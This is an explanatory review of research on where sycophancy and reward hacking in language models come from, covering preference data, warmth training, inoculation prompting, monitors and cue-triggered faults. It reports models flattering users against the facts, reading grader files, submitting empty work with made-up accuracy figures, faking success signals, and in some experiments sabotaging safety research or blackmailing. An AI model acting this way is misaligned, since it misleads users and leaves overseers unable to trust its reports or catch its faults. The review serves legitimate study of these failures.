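Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity in each model that accompanied agreement with the user, checked that strengthening it made the model more sycophantic (the effect was weak in OLMo 3), and measured how strongly each training example activated it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference learning scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many from supervised fine-tuning. In every model family, the four highest-scoring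 datasets were fine-tuning datasets, and the ones built around invented personas tended to score high. The researchers say this evidence suggests a cause but doesn't prove it.

Human approval can't be ruled out as a cause. In the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher for flattery than the rejected ones in all three families, so the raters or AI judges were still pushing toward it. The frontier models that wrote some of the fine-tuning examples had also been through preference learning. A small model that imitates those examples may therefore pick up a preference for agreement that came from other companies' raters.

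### Two more studies of training stages

Two studies from October 2026 help explain why researchers keep locating sycophancy at different training stages. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and found two behaviours with different origins.

One behaviour is deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known for being wrong. Post-training changed how much weight a claim got, but mostly didn't change which sources the models gave more weight to. The other behaviour is backing down in conversation. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned its answer more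 often than its base model did. This was already true after supervised fine-tuning. Preference learning then made backing down less frequent in Tülu 3 and more frequent in OLMo 2.

Yao and colleagues also show how a developer can misread its own test results. They define a model's lead as

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer before the user suggests anything. The push is how much of that lead the suggestion takes away. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

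Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, a lead of about 1.1 in log-odds. If a user's claim shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward the wrong answer, the model changes its answer. After post-training, the same model might give the two answers 95% and 2%, a lead of about 3.9, and the same shift would no longer change its answer. The developer would count fewer changed answers and conclude that the model had become less sycophantic, although the user's claim carried the same weight as before. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In conversation, however, higher confidence often didn't stop the models from changing their answers. OLMo 2 gave up even its most confident answers when the user named an alternative.

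*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the larger of the two October studies, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, each the path from one base model to one release. The researchers gave the model a short moral story, wrote its first verdict for it, and measured how much more often it abandoned that verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. In most lineages, models already backed down before post-training began. For OLMo 3 7B, the extra chance of abandoning the verdict rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when the developer added instruction-style text late in pre-training. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training as a whole raised or lowered it, typically by about 0.11.

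The October studies reached different conclusions about whether base models back down. This may be partly because Yao and colleagues let each model defend its own answer, while Huang and Cai wrote the answer for it. Newer base models may also have been trained on more text that resembles conversations with an assistant. Another comparison, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), found that four of five base models changed their answers only 0.2–4% as often as their post-trained versions, which points more to post-training as the cause.

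Yang and colleagues agree with the two October studies that a model has usually become sycophantic by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages can increase or reduce the sycophancy depending on the training recipe. This fits poorly with the idea that human raters taught an otherwise candid model to flatter.

### One method, opposite results

Blank and colleagues found the clearest exception in OLMo 3 itself. They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer in 11 ways. It gave in 12% of the time before preference learning and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues had found that preference learning raised the same model's rate by only 3.3 percentage points, but their rebuttals were more elaborate, and the model gave in to about 60% of them even before that stage.

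Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers in half of OLMo 3's preference data, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small Qwen model that wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues trained a model on that half alone, and it gave in 35% of the time. They then swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, and the rate fell to 0.6%. They kept the training method, the questions and the starting model the same.

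The same method produced anything from almost no sycophancy to nearly three times the starting level, depending on which model's answers the developer chose as preferred. This seriously weakens any simple claim that the method produces the failure, although no sensible developer would train on the swapped labels, which teach a model to prefer the weaker model's answers. The method still contributed, since imitating the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as learning from the comparison did.

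A developer couldn't have found the sycophancy by reading the training data. Of roughly 260,000 examples, only 11 showed a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model agreeing with something false. The sycophancy came from slight differences spread over the whole dataset. Two developers that use the same model to write their training answers could therefore both end up with sycophantic models, even if their data contains no flattering examples. Developers that use different models to write their answers don't share this cause.

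### If the cause comes before preference learning

If most sycophancy comes from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, more developers probably share the cause. Developers' pre-training text overlaps heavily, and they often get their example answers for fine-tuning from a few strong models. A company that replaced its human raters with an AI judge then couldn't conclude from that change that its own model is fine.

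The cause would still depend on each developer's data. OLMo 3 became much more willing to back down when its developer added instruction-style text, and the developer chose when and how much to add. Apertus also had some instruction-style sources in its pre-training text but didn't show the same jump. Even developers that start from the same base model can end up with different faults.

In one of Huang and Cai's stories, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend *because* the friend is deathly allergic to nuts, and the model has to judge whether that was wrong or acceptable. Meta and Nous Research each built an assistant from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model. When the user disagreed, the chance that the assistant would drop its assigned verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Nous Research's Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant.

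Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would make the released Tülu 3 8B back down under pressure. Using its own checkpoint from after preference learning removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for the model's behaviour without pressure. Using a sibling, a model that another developer had trained from the same base, removed 19%. For the 70B version, they tried to identify the fifth of questions on which it was most sensitive to pressure. A list based on its own earlier checkpoint was 90% right, and one based on a sibling was 50% right. Guessing would have been 20% right, so the sibling still had some predictive value.

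A rival's incident may therefore be fair evidence of how sycophantic a similarly trained model is, but it is poor evidence of the situations in which that model will be sycophantic. If a developer tries the rival's published examples on its own model and finds no sycophancy, the model may still be sycophantic on other prompts.

### Reward hacking in 13 models

There's less stage-by-stage evidence about reward hacking, but better evidence on how it differs between developers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all dating from 2025 or earlier, on the same tasks. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as cleaning data, investigating log files, speeding up a program and reconstructing damaged records. Each has an honest solution but also allows a shortcut.

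In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for records that matched certain conditions. It found the answers in a file that the grading system used and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures. Automatic rules flagged such behaviour from the record of each run, and a manual check of 50 flagged runs confirmed 94% of them.

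The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model took such a shortcut. The harder tasks have the same shortcuts but take more work to complete without them.

| Developer | Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
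| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Cheating rates vary about as much within a single company as between companies. OpenAI's o3 cheated 13 times as often as its GPT-4o, whose rate was much closer to Gemini 2.5 Flash's than to o3's. So a developer whose model resembles o3 should probably give more weight to cheating by a rival's similar model than to its own older chatbot's clean record.

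#### The DeepSeek siblings

Thaman argues that heavy reinforcement learning makes models more likely to cheat. His best evidence is a pair of DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pre-training. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four kinds of task and is far too large to be due to chance.

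Comparing V3 with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the rest of their post-training also differs. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, but it also never had the supervised fine-tuning that might have taught it to do the work properly. Either difference could explain the result, or both could. Which one does matters to rival developers, since nearly every commercial model gets supervised fine-tuning, including those with a lot of reinforcement learning. A better test would add reinforcement learning to V3 and change nothing else.

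Thaman found the same pattern at the other three companies, where the models that leaned more on reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning cheated more. If each company's result were a coin toss, all four would come out this way one time in 16. The Anthropic comparison, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at zero, is weaker than it looks because Sonnet 4.5 is the later model. Anthropic may have got better at preventing cheating between the two releases, which would be evidence for the other side of the debate.

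#### Clean results on easy tasks

The harder tasks matter most to a developer that thinks its model is unaffected. An honest solution to these tasks took a median of 23 tool calls (commands and other actions), compared with 12 for the standard tasks. All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the two models that never cheated on the standard tasks, rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, and a score of zero on the standard tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. But an increase in all 13 models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

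The models with low scores also had the largest relative increases. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose more than sixfold, while R1-Zero's rose by 60%. A developer that tests only on easy tasks will therefore underestimate its problem most when its scores are low. On the harder tasks, R1-Zero still cheated about 19 times as often as Opus 4.5, so some developers had done much better at resisting whatever pressure all these models are under.

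The test environment accounted for some of the cheating. When Thaman protected the grading files and tightened the checks, the average rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. Two developers whose models are equally prone to cheating could therefore report very different rates if only one protects its grading files.

### Newer models and internal models

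Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested newer models on 20 difficult programming problems, with three runs per problem. Nearly all of the eight models from five Chinese developers tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems, even though Gui had removed the answers from the environment. Claude Opus 4.8, tested for comparison, did not, except for one ambiguous action that Gui considers ordinary engineering.

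Gui blames the environments in which developers train these models. Developers often build these environments from public software projects, and if they do so carelessly, the real solution remains in the project's history. A model that finds it gets full marks and learns to look there again. Several developers could share this specific cause, and it would be easier to fix than a problem with reinforcement learning in general. But this explanation is a guess, because Gui tested finished models and couldn't see how their developers had trained them.

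Earlier Claude models had reportedly looked for answers in this way, but the Claude runs in Gui's tests were clean, so Anthropic seems to have had the same problem and solved it. That suggests that other developers share the cause and that a single developer can remove it. But 60 clean runs on 20 problems can't rule out that Claude still looks for answers in several per cent of runs, and Gui built his test software on Anthropic's development kit, which may have suited Claude better than the other models. He didn't test any GPT or Qwen models.

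Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, or never release them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down.

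The finding about hard tasks is more relevant here. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power. It based this assessment mainly on real incidents and on cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to benchmarks of how prone models are to misbehave. Thaman's benchmark is roughly of this kind.

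This is the best public evidence that the problem extends to companies' internal models, but it's much weaker evidence that the problem is the same at all four companies. METR let companies anonymise or remove confidential details, and tried not to invite comparisons between them. A company could also have dropped out at any point without the public finding out. METR was open about these limits, but they mean that readers can't tell whether agents cheated about equally often at each company or whether one company supplied most of the cases. A company that looks harder for incidents will also have more to report.

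### When a failure turns up everywhere

Together, these studies found sycophancy in every model family they tested and reward hacking in most of the models, including some from every developer in Thaman's comparison. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against inferring one shared cause from findings like these, arguing that a symptom alone can't identify the mechanism behind it. They see the pattern of Goodhart's law in many AI failures, but they don't claim that the failures share a settled cause.

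The same failure could appear at every developer for several reasons. Their training methods might produce it. They might have copied it from the answers of the same few models, as OLMo 3 did from Qwen's. They might each have made their own mistakes when building training tasks, which is easy because any gap in a test can reward cheating. Or the tasks themselves might invite cheating, so that any capable agent with a difficult job and access to the answer file will sometimes open it. A developer should respond differently in each case. A developer that never used a particular model's answers has little to fear from a problem that came from them, but a problem that comes from rewarding results alone could affect almost every developer.

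Separating these explanations requires changing one part of training and keeping the rest the same. Blank and colleagues did this for preference data and found that the data had a very large effect. The DeepSeek comparison comes close to doing so for reinforcement learning. Most other suspected causes have been studied only by comparing finished models, which differ in dozens of ways.

If a failure is already common, developers also learn less from a rival's incident than they might think. A developer that has read Thaman's results should already expect its coding model to cheat sometimes, especially on hard tasks, whether or not a rival has just reported an incident. It can still learn from an incident what triggered the behaviour, how far it went and why the tests missed it.

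### Small open models and frontier models

Nearly all the evidence about training stages comes from small open models, because their developers publish the checkpoints. Yang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Frontier models are much larger, and their developers can run far more reinforcement learning. The extra reinforcement learning could matter a great deal for sycophancy as well as cheating, since OLMo 3's biggest late rise in the Perez test came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

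The tests are also simpler than real use. Yao and colleagues read a single letter from a multiple-choice answer, while Huang and Cai read a one-word verdict. Neither method tests what a model does when it reasons at length before replying, or when someone asks it for advice over several weeks.

Evidence from open models may also overstate how much developers share. The Allen Institute for AI made both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so the three model families in Yang and colleagues' study come from only two developers. Tülu 3 was also built on a Meta model, and OLMo 3 was trained on output from Alibaba's models. Large companies can pay for their own data, so they have less need to borrow from other developers, but outsiders can't check how much they do.

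Model size alone may not be the main obstacle. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models with up to 72 billion parameters and got similar results for how strongly a claim influenced the model. Among the models that Blank and colleagues used to write training answers, the larger ones were often more sycophantic, so tests on small models may understate the problem. The large companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by running the same tests on their own models after each stage of training.

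## How far do one developer's own choices decide the outcome?

According to the lab-specific argument, each developer's own decisions matter more than the training stages it shares with its rivals. If changing one decision alone is enough to stop a model from cheating, a developer learns little about its own model from a rival's model that cheats, even if both developers use the same general method.

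A developer can take comfort from having trained its model differently only if someone has tested which of the differences protect the model. Every developer does some things differently from its rivals, and most of those differences probably have no effect on flattery or cheating.

For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta sent about 3,300 messages, each containing a claim by the user, to 14 released models from five companies. The models wrongly went along with the user at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Developers' choices probably explain much of that range, but comparing finished products doesn't test how much they explain or show which choices matter. Experiments that change one thing at a time can show which choices matter, though most use small models.

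### Who scores the answers, and by what rules

A developer that trains on human preferences has to choose whose preferences to collect. The Meta researchers compared which answers people preferred in three public datasets when a user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points when the two answers differed in this respect. In Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values, raters slightly favoured the answer that pushed back, by 2.3 points. The researchers didn't train models on these datasets, so it's unclear how much the choice of raters would change a model's behaviour.

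Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, 40 times with AI judges, using a different scoring guide each time. They picked 20 values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a guide for each. A matching guide for each value rewarded its opposite. The request to Opus didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

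In each run, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, the judge scored them, and training favoured the answers that beat the group's average. The strength of the push towards an answer depends on

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the answer's score, μ is the average score in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose two agreeable answers score 7.2 and two candid ones score 7.0. Then μ is 7.1 and σ is 0.1, so A is +1 for the agreeable answers and −1 for the candid ones. Scores of 9 and 5 would give exactly the same values of A. When nothing else separates the answers, a scoring guide that leans slightly towards agreement pushes the model as hard as one that leans heavily.

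After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value wrongly agreed with users 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained on its opposite and 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral guide. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, which has about a one in a million probability of happening by chance. The gap grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at the end of training.

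The individual results are much less certain. With about 3,300 test messages, each model's rate has a margin of error of roughly ±1.7 points, so the error bars overlap when two models in a pair differ by the average gap. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points, and is one of the few values that had a clear effect by itself.

The researchers had also picked these 20 values because they expected an AI judge to confuse them with agreement. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Three points is therefore roughly the effect of choosing values badly, at least in one small model over a short training run. That is a small fraction of the 48-point range among released models, and far less than the difference Blank and colleagues produced by swapping which model's answers counted as preferred. A developer whose scoring guide lists different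 values from a rival's has only a weak reason to think its model is safer.

### Training a model to be warm

Character training seems to have a larger effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with known answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

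The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether any fine-tuning would have raised error rates. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the original models' to 3 points above. So warmth, or something that came with it in the warm replies, probably caused the warm models' higher error rates.

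This is good evidence that one choice can make a model more sycophantic. It's also evidence that the choice has similar effects on different companies' models, since the five tested came from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI, and all five got worse. A developer that trains for warmth should therefore take a rival's failure with a warm persona seriously, though the tests give developers that train for directness a reason to worry less.

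Standard tests would have missed most of the damage. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on general knowledge and school mathematics.

Commercial character training may be more careful than this experiment. A developer could include examples of warm but honest disagreement, for instance from skilled therapists. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest trying this, but nobody knows yet whether it would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

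### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

A developer that finds its training tasks have loopholes can close them, penalise the model for using them, or do something that sounds perverse and tell the model that using them is fine. The last option is called inoculation prompting. Its best-known test is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025. The experiment went roughly like this:

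1. The researchers told a model about a few ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. One trick is to end the program before any test runs, while signalling success.
2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat.
3. They tested it on unrelated tasks. It had become worse in ways that nobody had rewarded: it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".
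4. They repeated the training with a line in the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat.
5. They removed the line and ran the unrelated tests again. The wider misbehaviour was 75–90% lower than before, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*.

According to MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model learns from its pre-training text that cheats tend to be bad characters in other ways too. When it cheats against its developer's wishes and earns a reward, training strengthens both the cheating and the bad character. If the instructions allow cheating, a well-meaning assistant could cheat too, so the reward no longer favours the bad character.

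A line of text changed what the model learned from the same tasks and rewards. Two developers could both find that their models cheat in training, but only one might end up with a model that also sabotages safety research. Dubiński and colleagues say that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

#### What happened when others tried it

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same effect in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. It learned to cheat and became more willing to do things like blackmail someone or frame a colleague. With an inoculation prompt, it still cheated, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports similar success with three smaller models with different pre-training,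 whose misalignment rates fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). The models usually learned to cheat, but this didn't reliably make them worse in other ways, and inoculation had no clear benefit in the one model where they tried it. Two runs with the smaller OLMo 3 model differed only in their random starting conditions. In a test where the model could frame a colleague for its own advantage, one of the resulting models did so 65% of the time and the other 39%. A developer that repeats its own training recipe may therefore get a different result.

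*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) reported almost no wider misbehaviour. The researchers trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of programming tasks with loopholes, and both models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and at one point it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on nearly all of the misalignment tests that Anthropic had used. This didn't change when the researchers reversed inoculation by telling one of the models during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model.

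Both models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code instead, so the difference probably lies in how each model learned to cheat. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had told their models about the tricks beforehand, while Kimi and GPT-OSS discovered them on their own. A model that learns a wide variety of tricks may also pick up techniques without learning that it is a cheat. Golechha and colleagues suggest that character training may give a model a stronger sense of who it is, so that it draws broader conclusions about itself from its own cheating. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

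So far, the evidence supports the lab-specific argument about what cheating leads to. Whether cheating spreads into sabotage or blackmail has depended heavily on the training set-up, so Anthropic's result is weak evidence that it will spread at a rival with a different set-up. The evidence gives less support to the argument about cheating itself, which appeared in all these projects once training rewarded it.

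### The starting model and the kind of cheat

Developers also start from different models. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a test of whether this matters. The group fine-tuned several open models on examples of 13 ways to cheat at programming problems, then gave them problems with 13 other loopholes. When told to look for loopholes, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B each found about 35%. When nobody mentioned loopholes, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The two models had seen the same examples and were about equally able to cheat, but GPT-OSS was at least five times as likely to cheat unprompted.

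The starting model clearly matters, but which one looks safer depends on the tasks. EleutherAI also found that Qwen models were very slow to learn cheating through reinforcement learning. But in another project, *Steering RL Training*, a smaller Qwen 3 model learned it within about 100 steps. Its one easy loophole was to overwrite the function that checked its answers. GPT-OSS can look resistant too. In one of Golechha and colleagues' set-ups, where models had seen the tricks described only in training documents, both GPT-OSS models failed to learn to cheat, while both OLMo models succeeded.

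Released models are just as inconsistent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted four kinds of loophole in 21 text-based games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, so that software could detect with certainty when a model used one. In single-player games, a model could open a file containing the answer or exploit a bug in the game's rules. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The table shows how often seven of the 12 models used each loophole, as a percentage of runs.

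| Model | Opened the answer file | Exploited a bug | Read opponent's instructions | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs less than any other model in the study, but was by far the most likely to tamper with what its opponent saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used three of the loopholes, but used the fourth in more than a third of runs. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting doesn't predict what it will do in another.

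When a rival's model opens answer files, a developer learns little about whether its own model will do the same. But if its own model doesn't open them in testing, the developer also learns little about whether it will exploit bugs, which every model in the study showed some tendency to do.

The numbers are rough because each model had only 25 runs, five on each of five games with bugs, so Gemini's 8% is two runs. The instructions also didn't forbid opening other files, and some models may have just been looking around. In a separate experiment with five models, forbidding cheating made all five cheat less but didn't stop them completely.

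### What monitoring can change

Monitoring a finished model changes how soon people notice bad behaviour and whether they stop it, but it doesn't change the model itself. If OpenAI had switched on its monitors before the Hugging Face incident, its security team would have heard about the attack sooner, but the agents would have been just as inclined to attack.

A developer can change what a model tends to do by using a monitor's verdicts in training. *Steering RL Training* tested this with the small Qwen model and its one loophole. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. The table shows how often it cheated after training, averaged over three runs for each treatment.

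| What the developer does during training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Closes the loophole | about 0% |
| Leaves the loophole open and does nothing | 79% |
| Penalises cheating, using a monitor that is always right | about 0% |
| Discards answers that the same monitor flags | 0.9% |
| Penalises cheating, using a monitor that is right 90% of the time | 15% |
| Penalises cheating, using a detector that reads the model's internal activity and is right about 80% of the time | 0% |

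This is the clearest support for the lab-specific argument. The cheating rate ranged from 79% to zero even though the starting model, the programming problems and the training method were the same throughout. A developer that had closed the loophole would have learned little from a rival that left it open.

The 15% figure comes from one run that learned to cheat and two that didn't, so a developer that trained its model only once could have gotten either result. Inoculation was also unpredictable here, with the model cheating rarely after some runs and almost all the time after others. Real developers also don't have a monitor that is always right, and they can't close a loophole that nobody has noticed.

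Catching a model's first cheat may be especially valuable. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. The models often took several games to discover the answer file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A monitor that stopped a model at its first use of the file would have prevented most of the cheating without any change to the model.

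Training also affects what a monitor can detect. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, so they work best when a model writes that it intends to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found that this could change with β, the setting that penalises a model for drifting from its starting point. With β at zero, their OLMo models usually reasoned openly about cheating. With β at 0.02, the models cheated about as often, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The researchers compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause. If β is the cause, two developers could use the same monitor on models that cheat equally often, and only one of them would detect the cheating.

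### A lower rate is not always a cure

The experiments above mostly measure how often a model misbehaves on a particular set of tests. The main objection to the lab-specific argument is that a developer's choices may lower this rate without removing the underlying tendency, so the misbehavior could return when the tasks get harder or the context changes. If so, the rival's incident is still a warning, and the developer's low rate mainly shows that its tests were too easy.

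Harder tasks do lead to more cheating. Roth and colleagues made three of their games progressively harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models cheated more at each step. Most models also cheated more on Thaman's harder tasks.

Sycophancy responds to context in a similar way. The Meta researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, much as a chatbot with a memory feature might. All 14 models became more likely to agree when they shouldn't, by 6.97 points on average, but the increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and only 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The objection is right that the tendency is common, but that doesn't mean every developer's models have it to the same degree.

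Later choices may also hide a fault without removing it, because many fixes come after the stages where Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy begins.

#### Faults that wait for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues show that ordinary tests can miss a fault completely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them normal and 20% fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to everyday questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, it gave a harmful answer 8.7% of the time, and the harmful answers weren't limited to recipes.

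Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, a format that resembled the insecure examples, the rate was 25%.

A developer's test results can be badly misleading in such a case. Let m₀ be the rate of bad answers without the cue, m₁ the rate with it, and q the share of real conversations that contain the cue. The overall rate is

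(1 − q) · m₀ + q · m₁.

If a model never gives bad answers without the cue (m₀ = 0) but gives them 25% of the time with it (m₁ = 25%), and the cue appears in 4% of conversations, then 1% of all answers will be bad. A developer who tested the model only without the cue would expect none. The same model would do far more harm in a coding product, where the cue is common, than in a recipe app.

Further training on good examples doesn't necessarily solve this. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, and it then passed the ordinary tests. With the coding cue, it still gave bad answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found a more worrying case, in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests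 where the model worked as an agent.

Inoculation has this weakness almost by design, since it teaches a model to misbehave under one set of instructions. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with an inoculating sentence in their instructions and almost never without it. *Countdown-Code* interprets this as evidence that the cheating depended on the prompt and wasn't deeply ingrained. A developer could equally see the prompt as a trigger that other people may set off by accident. In a study by Dubiński and colleagues, one group of models learned to claim to be Hitler under an inoculation prompt that told them to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. They almost never made the claim without instructions and nearly always made it with the original prompt, but instructions *never* to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger it.

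Realistic training seems to weaken an inoculation prompt's tendency to bring back bad behavior. GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers under such a prompt. When the prompt returned, the model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, but 11.6% if it had learned from its own, as it would in reinforcement learning. A DeepSeek model's rate was 3.1% when its training examples included written reasoning and 6.3% when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic's training has both features, which may be why inoculation worked so well there. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much of this effect remains in Claude.

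### How to tell a cure from suppression

A developer that thinks its choices have protected its model could compare it with one trained the same way but without the protective step, and with another that never had a chance to learn the fault. Under pressure, the protected model should still behave like the one that never learned the fault if the fault is gone, but should start to resemble the unprotected one if the fault is only suppressed.

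Making the tasks harder is an easy way to apply pressure. If the protected model cheats more as difficulty rises and the clean model doesn't, the protected model still has the tendency to cheat. If both cheat more, the cause may just be the tasks.

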